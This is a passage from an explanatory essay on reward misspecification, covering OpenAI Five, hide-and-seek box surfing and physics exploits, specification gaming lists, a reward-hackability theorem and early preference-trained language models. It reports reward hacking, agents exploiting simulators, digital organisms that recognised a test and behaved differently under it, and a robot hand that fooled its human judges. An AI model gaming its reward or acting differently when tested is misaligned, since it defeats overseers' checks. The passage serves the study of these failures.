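In the most informative test, OpenAI rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. To the team's surprise, it reached a rating of 155, well above the 100 of a bot that followed hand-written rules. The version that beat OG had a rating of 254. The agent learned much more slowly than with the full reward and played the opening less well, but it coordinated its fights near the end. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also counted rewards much further into the future in this run. In an earlier experiment on the one-against-one game, an agent rewarded only for the result similarly trained about ten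 times more slowly and reached 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best agent.

In runs with different team spirit values, complete selfishness worked best at the very start, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The runs were too short to test OpenAI's guess that full sharing works best later on.

The team added a penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map after noticing that all five heroes tended to stay together on one of the three main paths. Staying together earned more in the short term but gave up the resources on the other paths. In a test covering the early part of training, agents trained without the penalty did about as well.

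These tests suggest that the extra rewards mainly made learning faster. Dota 2 already had a correct reward, winning, which anyone could write in one line. The researchers rated their agents by games won against a fixed pool of opponents, so they could check the extra rewards against that goal. OpenAI had no such independent check on the boat in CoastRunners. Dota 2 is a far more complicated game, so complexity alone doesn't make hand-written rewards fail. They are much safer when a program can check the result exactly, and it is hard to see how a program could do that for a clean office or an elegant backflip.

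Human comparisons like those used in 2017 would probably have helped little in Dota 2, because a person can't tell from a clip of one or two seconds whether a ten-minute plan is working.

### Errors the agent survived

Even in this successful case, the reward differed from the goal. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the changed agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original. Its shaped reward stayed about the same, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had never found the improvement.

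The version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 also had a bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. In a comment on *jsevillamol's shortform*, jsevillamol took this as evidence against the common view that training magnifies small errors in a goal, but called it "hardly conclusive".

This example is useful evidence, but of a fairly harmless kind of error. Heroes reach level 25 late in a game, if at all, so the penalty probably rarely applied. It also gave the agent something to avoid, whereas the boat had found points it could collect repeatedly.

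## Hide-and-seek and box surfing, September 2019

Five months after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions, OpenAI published another experiment in which agents learned by playing against each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. After several hundred million games, the seekers began riding on top of boxes, which the researchers had not known was possible.

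The experiment came more than two years after OpenAI and DeepMind published their method for learning rewards from human comparisons, so it can't have motivated that method. It is still a useful case because the reward was about as simple as a hand-written reward can be, and the agents did what it rewarded.

### A reward with almost no shaping

The game runs in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that OpenAI and DeepMind also used for the 2017 robot tasks. Each team has one to three agents. An agent moves by applying a force to itself along the floor, and can also turn. It can grip an object in front of it, which then moves with it, or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The rooms and fixed walls change from game to game.

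A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 percent (96 steps), the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the rewards are:

$$r_{\text{hider}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if no seeker can see any hider} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{seeker}} = -\,r_{\text{hider}}$$

Every member of a team receives the same reward. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, so agents get no reward for touching, moving or locking objects.

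In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so the reward didn't need the subtraction that OpenAI Five used to keep both teams from gaining at once.

OpenAI trained the agents with PPO and self-play, on the same infrastructure it had used for OpenAI Five and its robot hand. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory. During training, the network that estimated an agent's future reward also received information about objects and other agents that that agent couldn't see.

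Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, from an interview with Bowen Baker, that the experiment ran nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel. At that rate, a game took about three and a half seconds on average.

### Six stages in 458 million games

The teams took turns finding strategies that beat the other side's latest one. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, because each team's progress sets the other a new and harder problem. They identify six stages:

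| Stage | Who learned it | What they did | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Both teams | Hiders ran away and seekers ran after them | Early in training |
| Forts | Hiders | Blocked doorways or built shelters with boxes and walls, then locked them | About 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers | Pushed a ramp against the fort, climbed it and jumped in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them | About 110 million |
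| Box surfing | Seekers | Used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Locked all the boxes before building a shelter | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which reports that box surfing began slightly later, after almost 390 million games.

Defending against the ramps required some cooperation. The hiders often had too little time to work together on both fetching the ramps and building a fort, so one collected ramps while another built. In some games, they pulled the ramps inside the fort instead of locking them at the edge.

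According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four stages surprised the researchers, and after ramp defence they suspected that the agents had nothing more to find. Surfing appeared about 270 million games later. It probably took so long because a seeker has to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grip it and steer, all without reward until it sees a hider. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that their agents needed so much experience because the reward was not directly aligned with the behaviour they eventually learned.

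The long delay matters for the claim that a careful designer can test a reward and a simulator before relying on them. Someone who stopped after 200 million games would have seen forts, ramps and ramp defence, but no sign that agents could ride boxes. Smaller experiments would have shown even less. When OpenAI reduced the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the network, to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games they were given.

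The stages also depended on the arena, and fewer of the six appeared when Baker and colleagues trained agents without walls. A seeker with no fort to enter has little use for a ramp, so it has no incentive to discover what it can do on top of a box.

### How a seeker rides a box

Surfing is possible because an agent can apply its movement force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. If it grips the box beneath it while doing so, the box moves with it.

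A person standing on a crate can't travel this way. When the person pulls the crate forwards by its edge, their feet push backwards on the lid, and the two forces cancel. The crate and its rider move only if something outside them pushes them, as the ground does for someone walking. The simulator moves them with a force that nothing outside them exerts.

Standard mechanics gives the result. Let F be the agent's movement force, m its mass, M the mass of the box, μ the coefficient of friction between the box and the floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If F is large enough to overcome friction, the agent and the box accelerate together at:

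$$a = \frac{F}{m + M} - \mu g$$

For the person on the crate, F is zero, because every force the person exerts acts between the person and the crate. The agents could already drag boxes while standing next to them. Climbing on top adds the agent's weight to the load on the floor, but the force was evidently still enough to move the box.

The boxes are too tall for a seeker to climb without a ramp. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena to make them useless, but a seeker can still move a box to a locked ramp and climb onto the box from there. On top of the box, the seeker can see over walls while moving.

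Box surfing can greatly increase the seekers' reward. If the hiders stay out of sight in a fort for the whole game, they earn 144 points each and every seeker loses 144. Suppose a seeker takes 60 steps to fetch a box, climb onto it and ride to the fort, and then keeps a hider in view until the end. Each seeker loses 60 points and gains 84, finishing with 24 instead of −144. The hiders' best response is to spend some of their 96 free steps locking the boxes, which they learned to do.

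Surfing exploited a mistake in OpenAI's model of how an agent moves. The physics simulator, MuJoCo, correctly computed the effect of the force it received. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about unexpected AI behaviour, is therefore slightly misleading when it describes surfing as exploiting a bug in the simulator. OpenAI's caption, which the collection quotes, attributes surfing to the agents' "actuation mechanism".

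The distinction affects the remedy. A rule that an agent can push itself only while touching the floor would probably have ended surfing, without any repair to the physics engine or change to the reward.

### Runaway hiders and vanishing ramps

OpenAI's announcement ended with a section of four short clips called "Surprising behaviors". They show box surfing, hiders running away forever, hiders removing ramps from the arena, and seekers launching themselves into the air. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the captions. The clips and captions are most of the evidence for these exploits, and OpenAI doesn't report how often each one occurred.

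The endless running came from an early version of the game. According to Dharna and colleagues, who drew on the announcement and on information from their co-author Jeff Clune, the playing field had no boundary. Hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they would always win. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in its caption that hiders learned to run off with a box only "in rare cases", when there was no explicit penalty for leaving. Perhaps hiders learned the trick in few training runs, but it nearly always worked in those runs.

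Children playing hide-and-seek usually agree on how far away they may hide, or assume that nobody will leave the neighbourhood. The original reward contained no such rule. OpenAI's researchers added walls around the arena and a 10-point penalty for agents that went too far outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume the penalty was a backup in case agents found a way through the walls.

The size of the penalty makes sense only if an agent incurs it repeatedly. A hider gets 2 points more per step when hidden than when seen, so it could make up for a single 10-point penalty in five steps. If the penalty applies on every step outside, a hider that leaves gets 1 − 10 = −9 points per step even when perfectly hidden. It would get −1 by staying inside in plain view, so it has no reason to leave.

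This penalty is a hand-written patch, like the points a designer might subtract for a broken vase. The patch was easy to write because the simulator tracks every agent's position, so a program can check whether one is too far away. The researchers had to see the behaviour before they knew that the game needed a boundary. They could watch it safely, and changing the rule required only another training run.

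*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of agents trained on flawed rewards, lists the endless running as a case of reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues classify it as an exploit of the environment, but acknowledge that it would fit either category. Both views are reasonable, because designers can enforce a boundary with either a wall in the environment or a penalty in the reward.

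The ramp trick more clearly exploits a fault in the simulator. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which made it pass through the wall. Removing the ramp is a better defence than locking it, because seekers can't use it to climb onto boxes once it is gone. The penalty for leaving the arena applies to agents, so a hider that stays inside can push the ramp out without being penalised.

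In its caption, OpenAI attributes the vanishing ramps to MuJoCo's contact physics. Such simulators advance in small time steps, and when two solid objects overlap slightly, they compute forces that push the objects apart. An object that an agent drives hard into a corner may sink so far into the wall that these forces push it out on the far side. OpenAI doesn't describe the mechanism in this detail, but simulated objects commonly get through walls this way.

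Seekers also exploited contact errors. If they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they shot upwards, presumably because the simulator separated the overlapping objects with too much force. The launch would have let them get over walls and into hiding places they couldn't reach from the ground.

In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues gave the hiders food to protect. The hiders trapped the seekers instead of building a fort around the food, as one might have expected. This strategy doesn't seem to require a fault in either the physics or the reward, since seekers who can't get out can't reach the food. It may also be easier than guarding the food, particularly if the seekers can't move at the start of the game.

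### A success with "unwanted behaviors"

OpenAI presented the experiment as a success, writing in its announcement that competition between agents might one day produce "extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Baker and colleagues start from a problem that also motivated the work on human preferences. They write that specifying reward functions, or collecting demonstrations, can be "time consuming and costly". They add that an agent trained on one specified task has little left to learn once it can do that task.

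Christiano and colleagues had used human judges. Baker and colleagues instead wanted to write one simple reward for a competitive game and let the players create tasks for each other. Nobody had to write a reward for building a fort or carrying a ramp, because competing against the other team made those skills worth learning. They did not propose human feedback, which would have brought back some of the work they were trying to avoid.

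To support their case, the researchers compared competition with a method that rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. Agents trained this way moved objects around without apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. OpenAI describes the difference as qualitative, which means that the researchers used human judgment after training to evaluate which agents' behaviour was easier for people to interpret.

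The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on their impressions, so they tested whether the agents could apply their skills to other tasks. Hide-and-seek agents did better than the alternatives on many of these tests, but not by much. They could place boxes precisely when building a shelter during a game, but they could not use that ability in a new setting with only a little additional training. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that their knowledge might not be organized the way a human's is.

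Near the end of their paper, Baker and colleagues write that the agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, and they name surfing, running away behind boxes and errors in the physics. They call for research on ways to build environments without these "unwanted behaviors", citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

That response is sensible, because surfing and the vanishing ramps came from the simulated world, and a more accurate one would not have allowed them. The announcement also says that environments are difficult to build and that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine. Baker told Benson that the team had gained "a lot of intuition and tools" for building environments, which should speed up later projects.

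### Whether surfing was a failure

Unlike the CoastRunners boat, a surfing seeker achieves the object of the game, which is to find the hiders. If the goal is to win at hide-and-seek, surfing is a way to do that, and the score correctly counts it as a success.

News coverage and OpenAI's own publicity made the agents sound less obedient than they were. A TechCrunch report republished by the World Economic Forum was headlined *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), but no rule of the game forbade riding a box. The article itself more accurately describes surfing as an unintended feature of the game world. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI wrote on Twitter, in a post reproduced by The Sociable, that the agents had learned to "break our simulated physics". That fairly describes a ramp passing through a wall, but surfing violates only real-world physics.

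Baker told Quanta Magazine that the researchers had not expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did," and told Benson that it was probably what had surprised them most. They did not treat it as a failure, and people comparing video clips might well have preferred the surfing seeker too.

The researchers wanted to find out whether competition could teach agents skills relevant to the physical world, and winning at hide-and-seek was a convenient measure of progress. Surfing was a poor result for that purpose, because a robot that learned it in simulation would climb onto a real box, pull at the edges and stay where it was. Dharna and colleagues similarly write that the designers had wanted creative strategies of the sort people might try, without help from flaws in the physics.

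Winning was therefore a proxy, even though it was the exact goal of the game. It matched the researchers' aim as long as the simulated world resembled the real one in the ways that mattered. Once the seekers found a difference between the two, they could win more games while learning something with no use outside the simulator. The researchers would have had to correct the movement rule or add a penalty for moving while off the ground, because a more carefully written score for hide-and-seek would not have helped. Such a penalty is easy to write after somebody has seen box surfing happen.

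Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the unwanted behaviours, but it is also the fifth of the six stages they present as their main result, and the sixth is locking the boxes to prevent it. These last two stages went beyond what the researchers had foreseen, and both depend on the flaw in the movement rule. Without the flaw, the experiment might have ended at ramp defence after about 110 million games. Forts, ramps and ramp defence would still have been good evidence for their thesis, since none of these strategies depends on the flaw.

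Some outside researchers doubted the experiment was much of an advance, for reasons unrelated to surfing. Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that it was nice to know such behaviour was possible but hardly surprising after the results in Dota and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint, of the University of Stuttgart, asked whether work like this aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability to solve problems they have never met. Surfing fits the first description well, because it is an adaptation to a world in which an agent can push itself forwards without touching the ground.

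*AgentGarten* (2026) used a version of the game in which the agents already knew something about the real world. A pretrained AI model played both roles, with one hider and one seeker taking turns. The model saw the arena through generated first-person images, acted by writing short Python programs, and kept written notes on what had worked. Each round had five games. Hiders were building shelters out of panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10. One seeker that fell short on its first jump moved the ramp closer and tried again.

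The researchers warn against using these numbers to compare learning speed directly, because the 2019 agents started with random networks and had to learn what a ramp was good for. They report no surfing by the newer agents, but this doesn't establish that an agent with human knowledge prefers human strategies. The newer agents had played only about 50 games by round 10, while the 2019 seekers had played 380 million before one of them rode a box. The newer agents also moved by a different set of commands.

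## How the exploits became an argument for human judgment, 2017 to 2022

OpenAI's hide-and-seek researchers responded to box surfing by calling for better simulated environments. Some other writers cited the boat, and at least one text also cited box surfing, when recommending that agents learn their goals from people.

### Who cited which exploit

OpenAI's original post had already suggested human feedback as one of several possible ways to stop the boat. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) argued for learning rewards from human judgment but did not mention the boat. Amodei, who had worked on both the post and the paper, discussed the paper in several interviews that summer and connected it to the boat in one of them.

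Jeff Kaufman's notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), present the case for learning rewards from human judgment without mentioning an exploit. According to the notes, most AI research had gone into making predictions and choosing actions, because many hard problems have goals that are simple to state, such as winning at Go. For other problems, people know what a good solution would be but can't code it as a reward. Amodei worried that prediction and action might get far ahead of the work on goals, and gave the preference paper as an example of how that work could catch up. Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), a short item about an interview in WIRED, also mentions no exploit and describes human ratings as a replacement for complicated reward functions.

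Amodei told the story of the boat as an example of reward hacking in his interview with Wiblin, a month after the preference paper. He concluded that a small change in a reward can cause a large change in behaviour, and that someone who reads a reward function may have no idea what it will lead to. When Wiblin asked about progress on such problems, Amodei discussed the preference paper. He said a short script can check who has won at chess or Go, but a good conversation takes far more information to describe. A programmer who tries will either write something very long and make mistakes, or write something short and leave out most of the goal. He called the paper a little progress on one safety problem, and added that people wouldn't want AI systems tricking them.

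In March 2018, Lehman, Clune and colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by variation and selection. These researchers score each candidate with a fitness function, which plays the role of the reward in reinforcement learning, and the high scorers reproduce. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs in this way, had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed. Lehman and colleagues present such cases mainly as evidence that evolution is creative in any medium, including a computer.

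A month later, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started a public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, with 30 entries. It had about 60 by April 2020, including the boat and the hide-and-seek exploits. The list also includes the robot hand that fooled its human judges and four Atari agents that exploited reward models. These examples show that rewards based on human judgment can be exploited too, which weakens the list as an argument against hand-written rewards.

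Krakovna and colleagues give the most compact version of the argument in the article they published that month. After the boat and the flipped Lego brick, they suggest learning the reward from human feedback, because it is often easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify it. Their next example is the robot hand. The text of the article doesn't mention hide-and-seek.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) cite the boat and the surfing seekers as examples of specification gaming. They later describe three remedies: demonstrations, human feedback, and inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as one piece of evidence about what its designer wants. But they don't claim that feedback would have stopped the surfing. They write that developers usually notice simulator exploits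 well before deployment, and that policymakers should worry more about slow, subtle failures, such as a recommendation system that keeps some users engaged by showing them extremist content.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Designers reward a proxy, and somewhere the proxy and the goal come apart.
2. Training finds the places where they come apart.
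3. People recognize good behaviour more easily than they can write a rule for it.
4. Agents should therefore learn their rewards from people's judgments.

A proxy reward can differ from the true goal without the difference mattering. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (another version has "Gaming" in the title), Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a reward for only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse choice above a better one. But if the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more. Roughly, the owner in this example can safely leave rooms out of the reward if together they are worth no more than any single room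 it includes.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* trained agents on deliberately flawed proxy rewards. By Skalse and colleagues' rough count, this led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so even deliberate flaws did not always cause it. Because the flaws were deliberate, the figure is little help in estimating how often an ordinary designer's reward would fail.

The best supported step is that training finds the gaps, though it may take a long time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Skalse and colleagues mention a case in which better tuning led the simulated runner Half-Cheetah to discover a way of cartwheeling so much faster than earlier gaits that it broke the simulator. A reward that has worked for years can therefore fail when somebody improves the training.

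In Lehman and colleagues' collection, the best illustration of the claim that people recognize what they can't specify comes from geophysics. Marc Schoenauer's team evolved models of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from the field as the fitness function. The models scored very high, but they were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and an expert who saw them said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution. No one had thought to write a rule against such layouts. But the experimenters had been delighted with the same results until the expert saw them, so recognizing the bad answer was easy only for someone who knew the subject.

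Even if all of this holds, the conclusion also requires that people's judgments reach the agent without new errors, and that learning from them works better than the alternatives, which include demonstrations, inverse reward design and a better hand-written reward. Having a human in the loop also doesn't prevent exploits if that person follows a fixed rule. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing litter. The dolphin hid trash in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

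### Would raters have stopped the boat or the surfers?

There seems to be no published experiment on either question, so the answers here are reasoning, not evidence.

In the invented example used earlier, the boat takes about six seconds to complete a circle, so a 1.7-second clip like those in the Atari experiments would show less than a third of it. A contractor would see the boat turning and perhaps hitting a target. If the other clip showed the boat driving along an empty stretch of the course, the contractor, who has to choose the clip in which better things happen, could easily pick the one with the target. After enough choices like that, the reward model would learn to give high rewards for hitting targets, and the agent might well go back to circling in the lagoon.

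A rater can see a fire, a collision or a boat going the wrong way in a second or two, and would count these against the circling boat. A rater who had played the game would also know that the lagoon is off the route. In Enduro, contractors given a one-line description of the goal favoured progress towards passing other cars. Comparisons would therefore probably have stopped the boat from circling, provided somebody told the raters that the goal was to finish the race. If people judged whole episodes, as OpenAI's post had suggested, they would almost certainly notice the circling. However, a single verdict on a whole race gives the agent little information about which turn was the mistake.

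Box surfing is a harder case for human judgment, because raters might well prefer the seeker on the box. If OpenAI had spread 5,500 comparisons, the number used per Atari game, evenly over the 458 million hide-and-seek games, about 940 would have fallen between the first surfing and the hiders' defence against it. That is plenty for raters to notice a common behaviour, but noticing it only helps if they object. They might object if the instructions asked them to mark down anything a real body couldn't do, but a researcher who knew to write that instruction could have corrected the movement rule instead.

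### Selected stories and easy repairs

One objection is that these are anecdotes, collected because they are strange. Lehman and colleagues openly describe asking digital evolution researchers for stories and choosing a "greatest hits" collection from the 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues write that the most common type of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected, but that is an impression, and it concerns only the surprises.

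The usual reply, that a single failure is enough where failure has serious consequences, is fair for a self-driving car. It doesn't help anyone decide how to write the reward for a video game, and it applies equally to failures of learned rewards.

A second objection is that OpenAI could simply have rewarded the boat for finishing the race. Amodei told Wiblin that the points couldn't be changed because they were part of the game, but OpenAI could have chosen a different reward, so the objection seems right for the boat.

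The reply is that in more complicated tasks, fixing one flaw in the scoring often exposes another. Lehman and colleagues give several examples. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity got. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying. When he varied the test, they did the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so many passed. His third attempt worked. William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every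 atom at the same point. The physicists working with him patched their model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Other fixes worked immediately. In one experiment, networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous but learned only that food and poison alternated. Shuffling the order solved the problem. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, because a loophole looks obvious once someone has described it.

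In most of these stories, a person saw that the behaviour was wrong and rewrote the rule. This supports having people watch what agents do more strongly than it supports replacing the rule with a model of their judgments.

### Trial and error as the culprit

Booth, Knox and colleagues suggest in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that much of the fault lies in how people write rewards. They surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid.

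The agent's task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise was a correct answer, and the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added shaping, and 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts.

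One participant's numbers show how this happens:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the reward looks like a sensible ranking of how pleasant each state is. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points walking to the food and 10 points from about ten steps of eating, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and less if the agent gets thirsty on the way out. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns at least 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

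Most participants (83 percent) talked about rewards this way, as ratings of each state, although training adds the rewards up. The objection is therefore partly right. Many bad rewards come from a habit that designers could unlearn, and where a program can check the real goal, designers can often reward that goal directly. But the study covers a single small task chosen to have such a goal, so it doesn't show how to reward something a program can't easily check, such as the elegance of a backflip.

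It also offers little support for using human feedback, because Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts who gave feedback to agents were short-sighted in the same way. Comparing two short clips encourages this short-sightedness, because the clip of the agent drinking doesn't show the long walk it is avoiding.

A reward function written by trial and error can also fail when the learning algorithm changes. One participant's reward function led to an average total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Some learned reward models had a similar weakness. They worked in the training run that produced them but failed to train a second agent.

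### What the hackability theorem implies

The remaining objection is that a learned reward is just another proxy. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a 2019 case in which a robot had to push an object onto a marker. Its reward came from a classifier trained on pictures of success. The robot found a peculiar arm position for which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was nowhere near the marker.

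Skalse and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here J is a policy's average return. If no such pair exists, then no change that improves the proxy score can reduce the true score.

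The theorem covers stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability, in environments with finitely many states and actions. According to the abstract, two rewards can be unhackable over the set of all such policies only if one of them is constant, meaning that it values every policy equally. The full theorem also allows the case where both rewards rank all policies identically.

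The cleaning robot shows why chance makes such a difference. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom was safe when the robot had to choose a fixed set of rooms. Now let it flip a coin (an extension of Skalse and colleagues' example):

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean only the attic, and only if the coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy now prefers the worse policy. The general reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

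$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

F counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift these counts slightly in every direction the environment permits. Unless the two rewards agree on all of these directions, some small shift will raise one sum and lower the other. The same problem arises among policies that are nearly the best under the proxy, because small shifts are possible there too.

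A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will almost never rank every policy exactly as its human judges would, which makes it hackable by this definition. Nearly every hand-written reward is hackable too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

It also ignores the size of the error. Suppose a reward model values the attic and the bedroom correctly but the kitchen at 0.99 instead of 1. It will rank cleaning the attic 99.5 percent of the time (0.995) above always cleaning the kitchen (0.99), although their true values are 0.995 and 1. The pair of reward functions is hackable, but the mistake loses only 0.005 points, and a robot that maximizes the learned reward still cleans all three rooms. If it were rewarded only for the attic, it might leave the other two dirty.

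Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that hackability does not guarantee hacking. The definition counts even behaviour that training would never produce, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is thus stronger than the theorem supports. Their more modest practical advice is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. Experiments are needed to determine how far such training can go before errors in the learned reward matter.

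## Human judgment as the reward for language models, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI later measured how far training can push a learned reward in language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The first results came on September 19, 2019, when OpenAI announced its first language model trained on human preferences. Its hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, is dated two days earlier.

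Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing book passages in a happy tone, continuing them with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) kept the comparisons and reward model of the 2017 preference paper and used PPO as the training algorithm. Tom Brown, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both papers. The policy was now the language model, an action was the choice of a token, and an episode was one finished text. People picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two clips, since they had to read the original passage however many texts they compared.

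Writing involves no simulated physics, so any exploit would probably involve the reward model or the people behind it.

The paper describes the earlier experiments only as work in relatively simple simulated environments and doesn't mention the boat or any other game exploit. It is motivated by tasks for which good examples are scarce and "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". Its main example is ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one a person wrote. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Romain Paulus and colleagues that training on such a metric can make summaries worse. Language researchers thus had evidence against hand-written rewards from their own field, independent of the games.

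### A penalty for drifting

Unlike a game agent, which starts out acting at random, GPT-2 could already write fluent English, and further training could ruin that fluency. In one test, a program scored texts for positive tone, and with no constraint on the model, it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

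$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the passage, y is the model's text, and r is the reward model's score. The original model would write y with probability ρ, and the model in training writes it with probability π. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6. With the β of 0.1 that the researchers used for news articles, the penalty is 0.46, about half the typical spread in the reward model's scores.

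The average of this logarithm over the texts the trained model writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. On the two style tasks, the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 6 and 10. At a divergence of 10, a typical text is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the original.

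The penalty keeps the text fluent and on topic, which the reward model for style was never meant to check. It also keeps the model near the kind of text that people have actually compared. But it only sets a price. For a fixed reward, the best possible policy is:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model is 10²⁰ times less likely to write a piece of gibberish than a sensible sentence. With β at 0.1, the two become equally likely once the reward model scores the gibberish 4.6 points higher. With the β of 0.03 used for Reddit posts, 1.4 points is enough.

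On the style tasks, the method worked well with only 5,000 comparisons. People preferred the trained model's text to the original's 88 percent of the time for happy tone and 86 percent for description. They also preferred it 77 percent of the time to text from a model rewarded by a classifier of Amazon reviews. This is decent evidence that asking people about the actual task works better than using a convenient measure from a similar one.

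### Summaries that copied

Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 human labels, the model copied most of its sentences directly from the source text, 71 percent of them for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labelers liked this copying, and preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the model's summary 55 percent of the time for Reddit and 60 percent for news.

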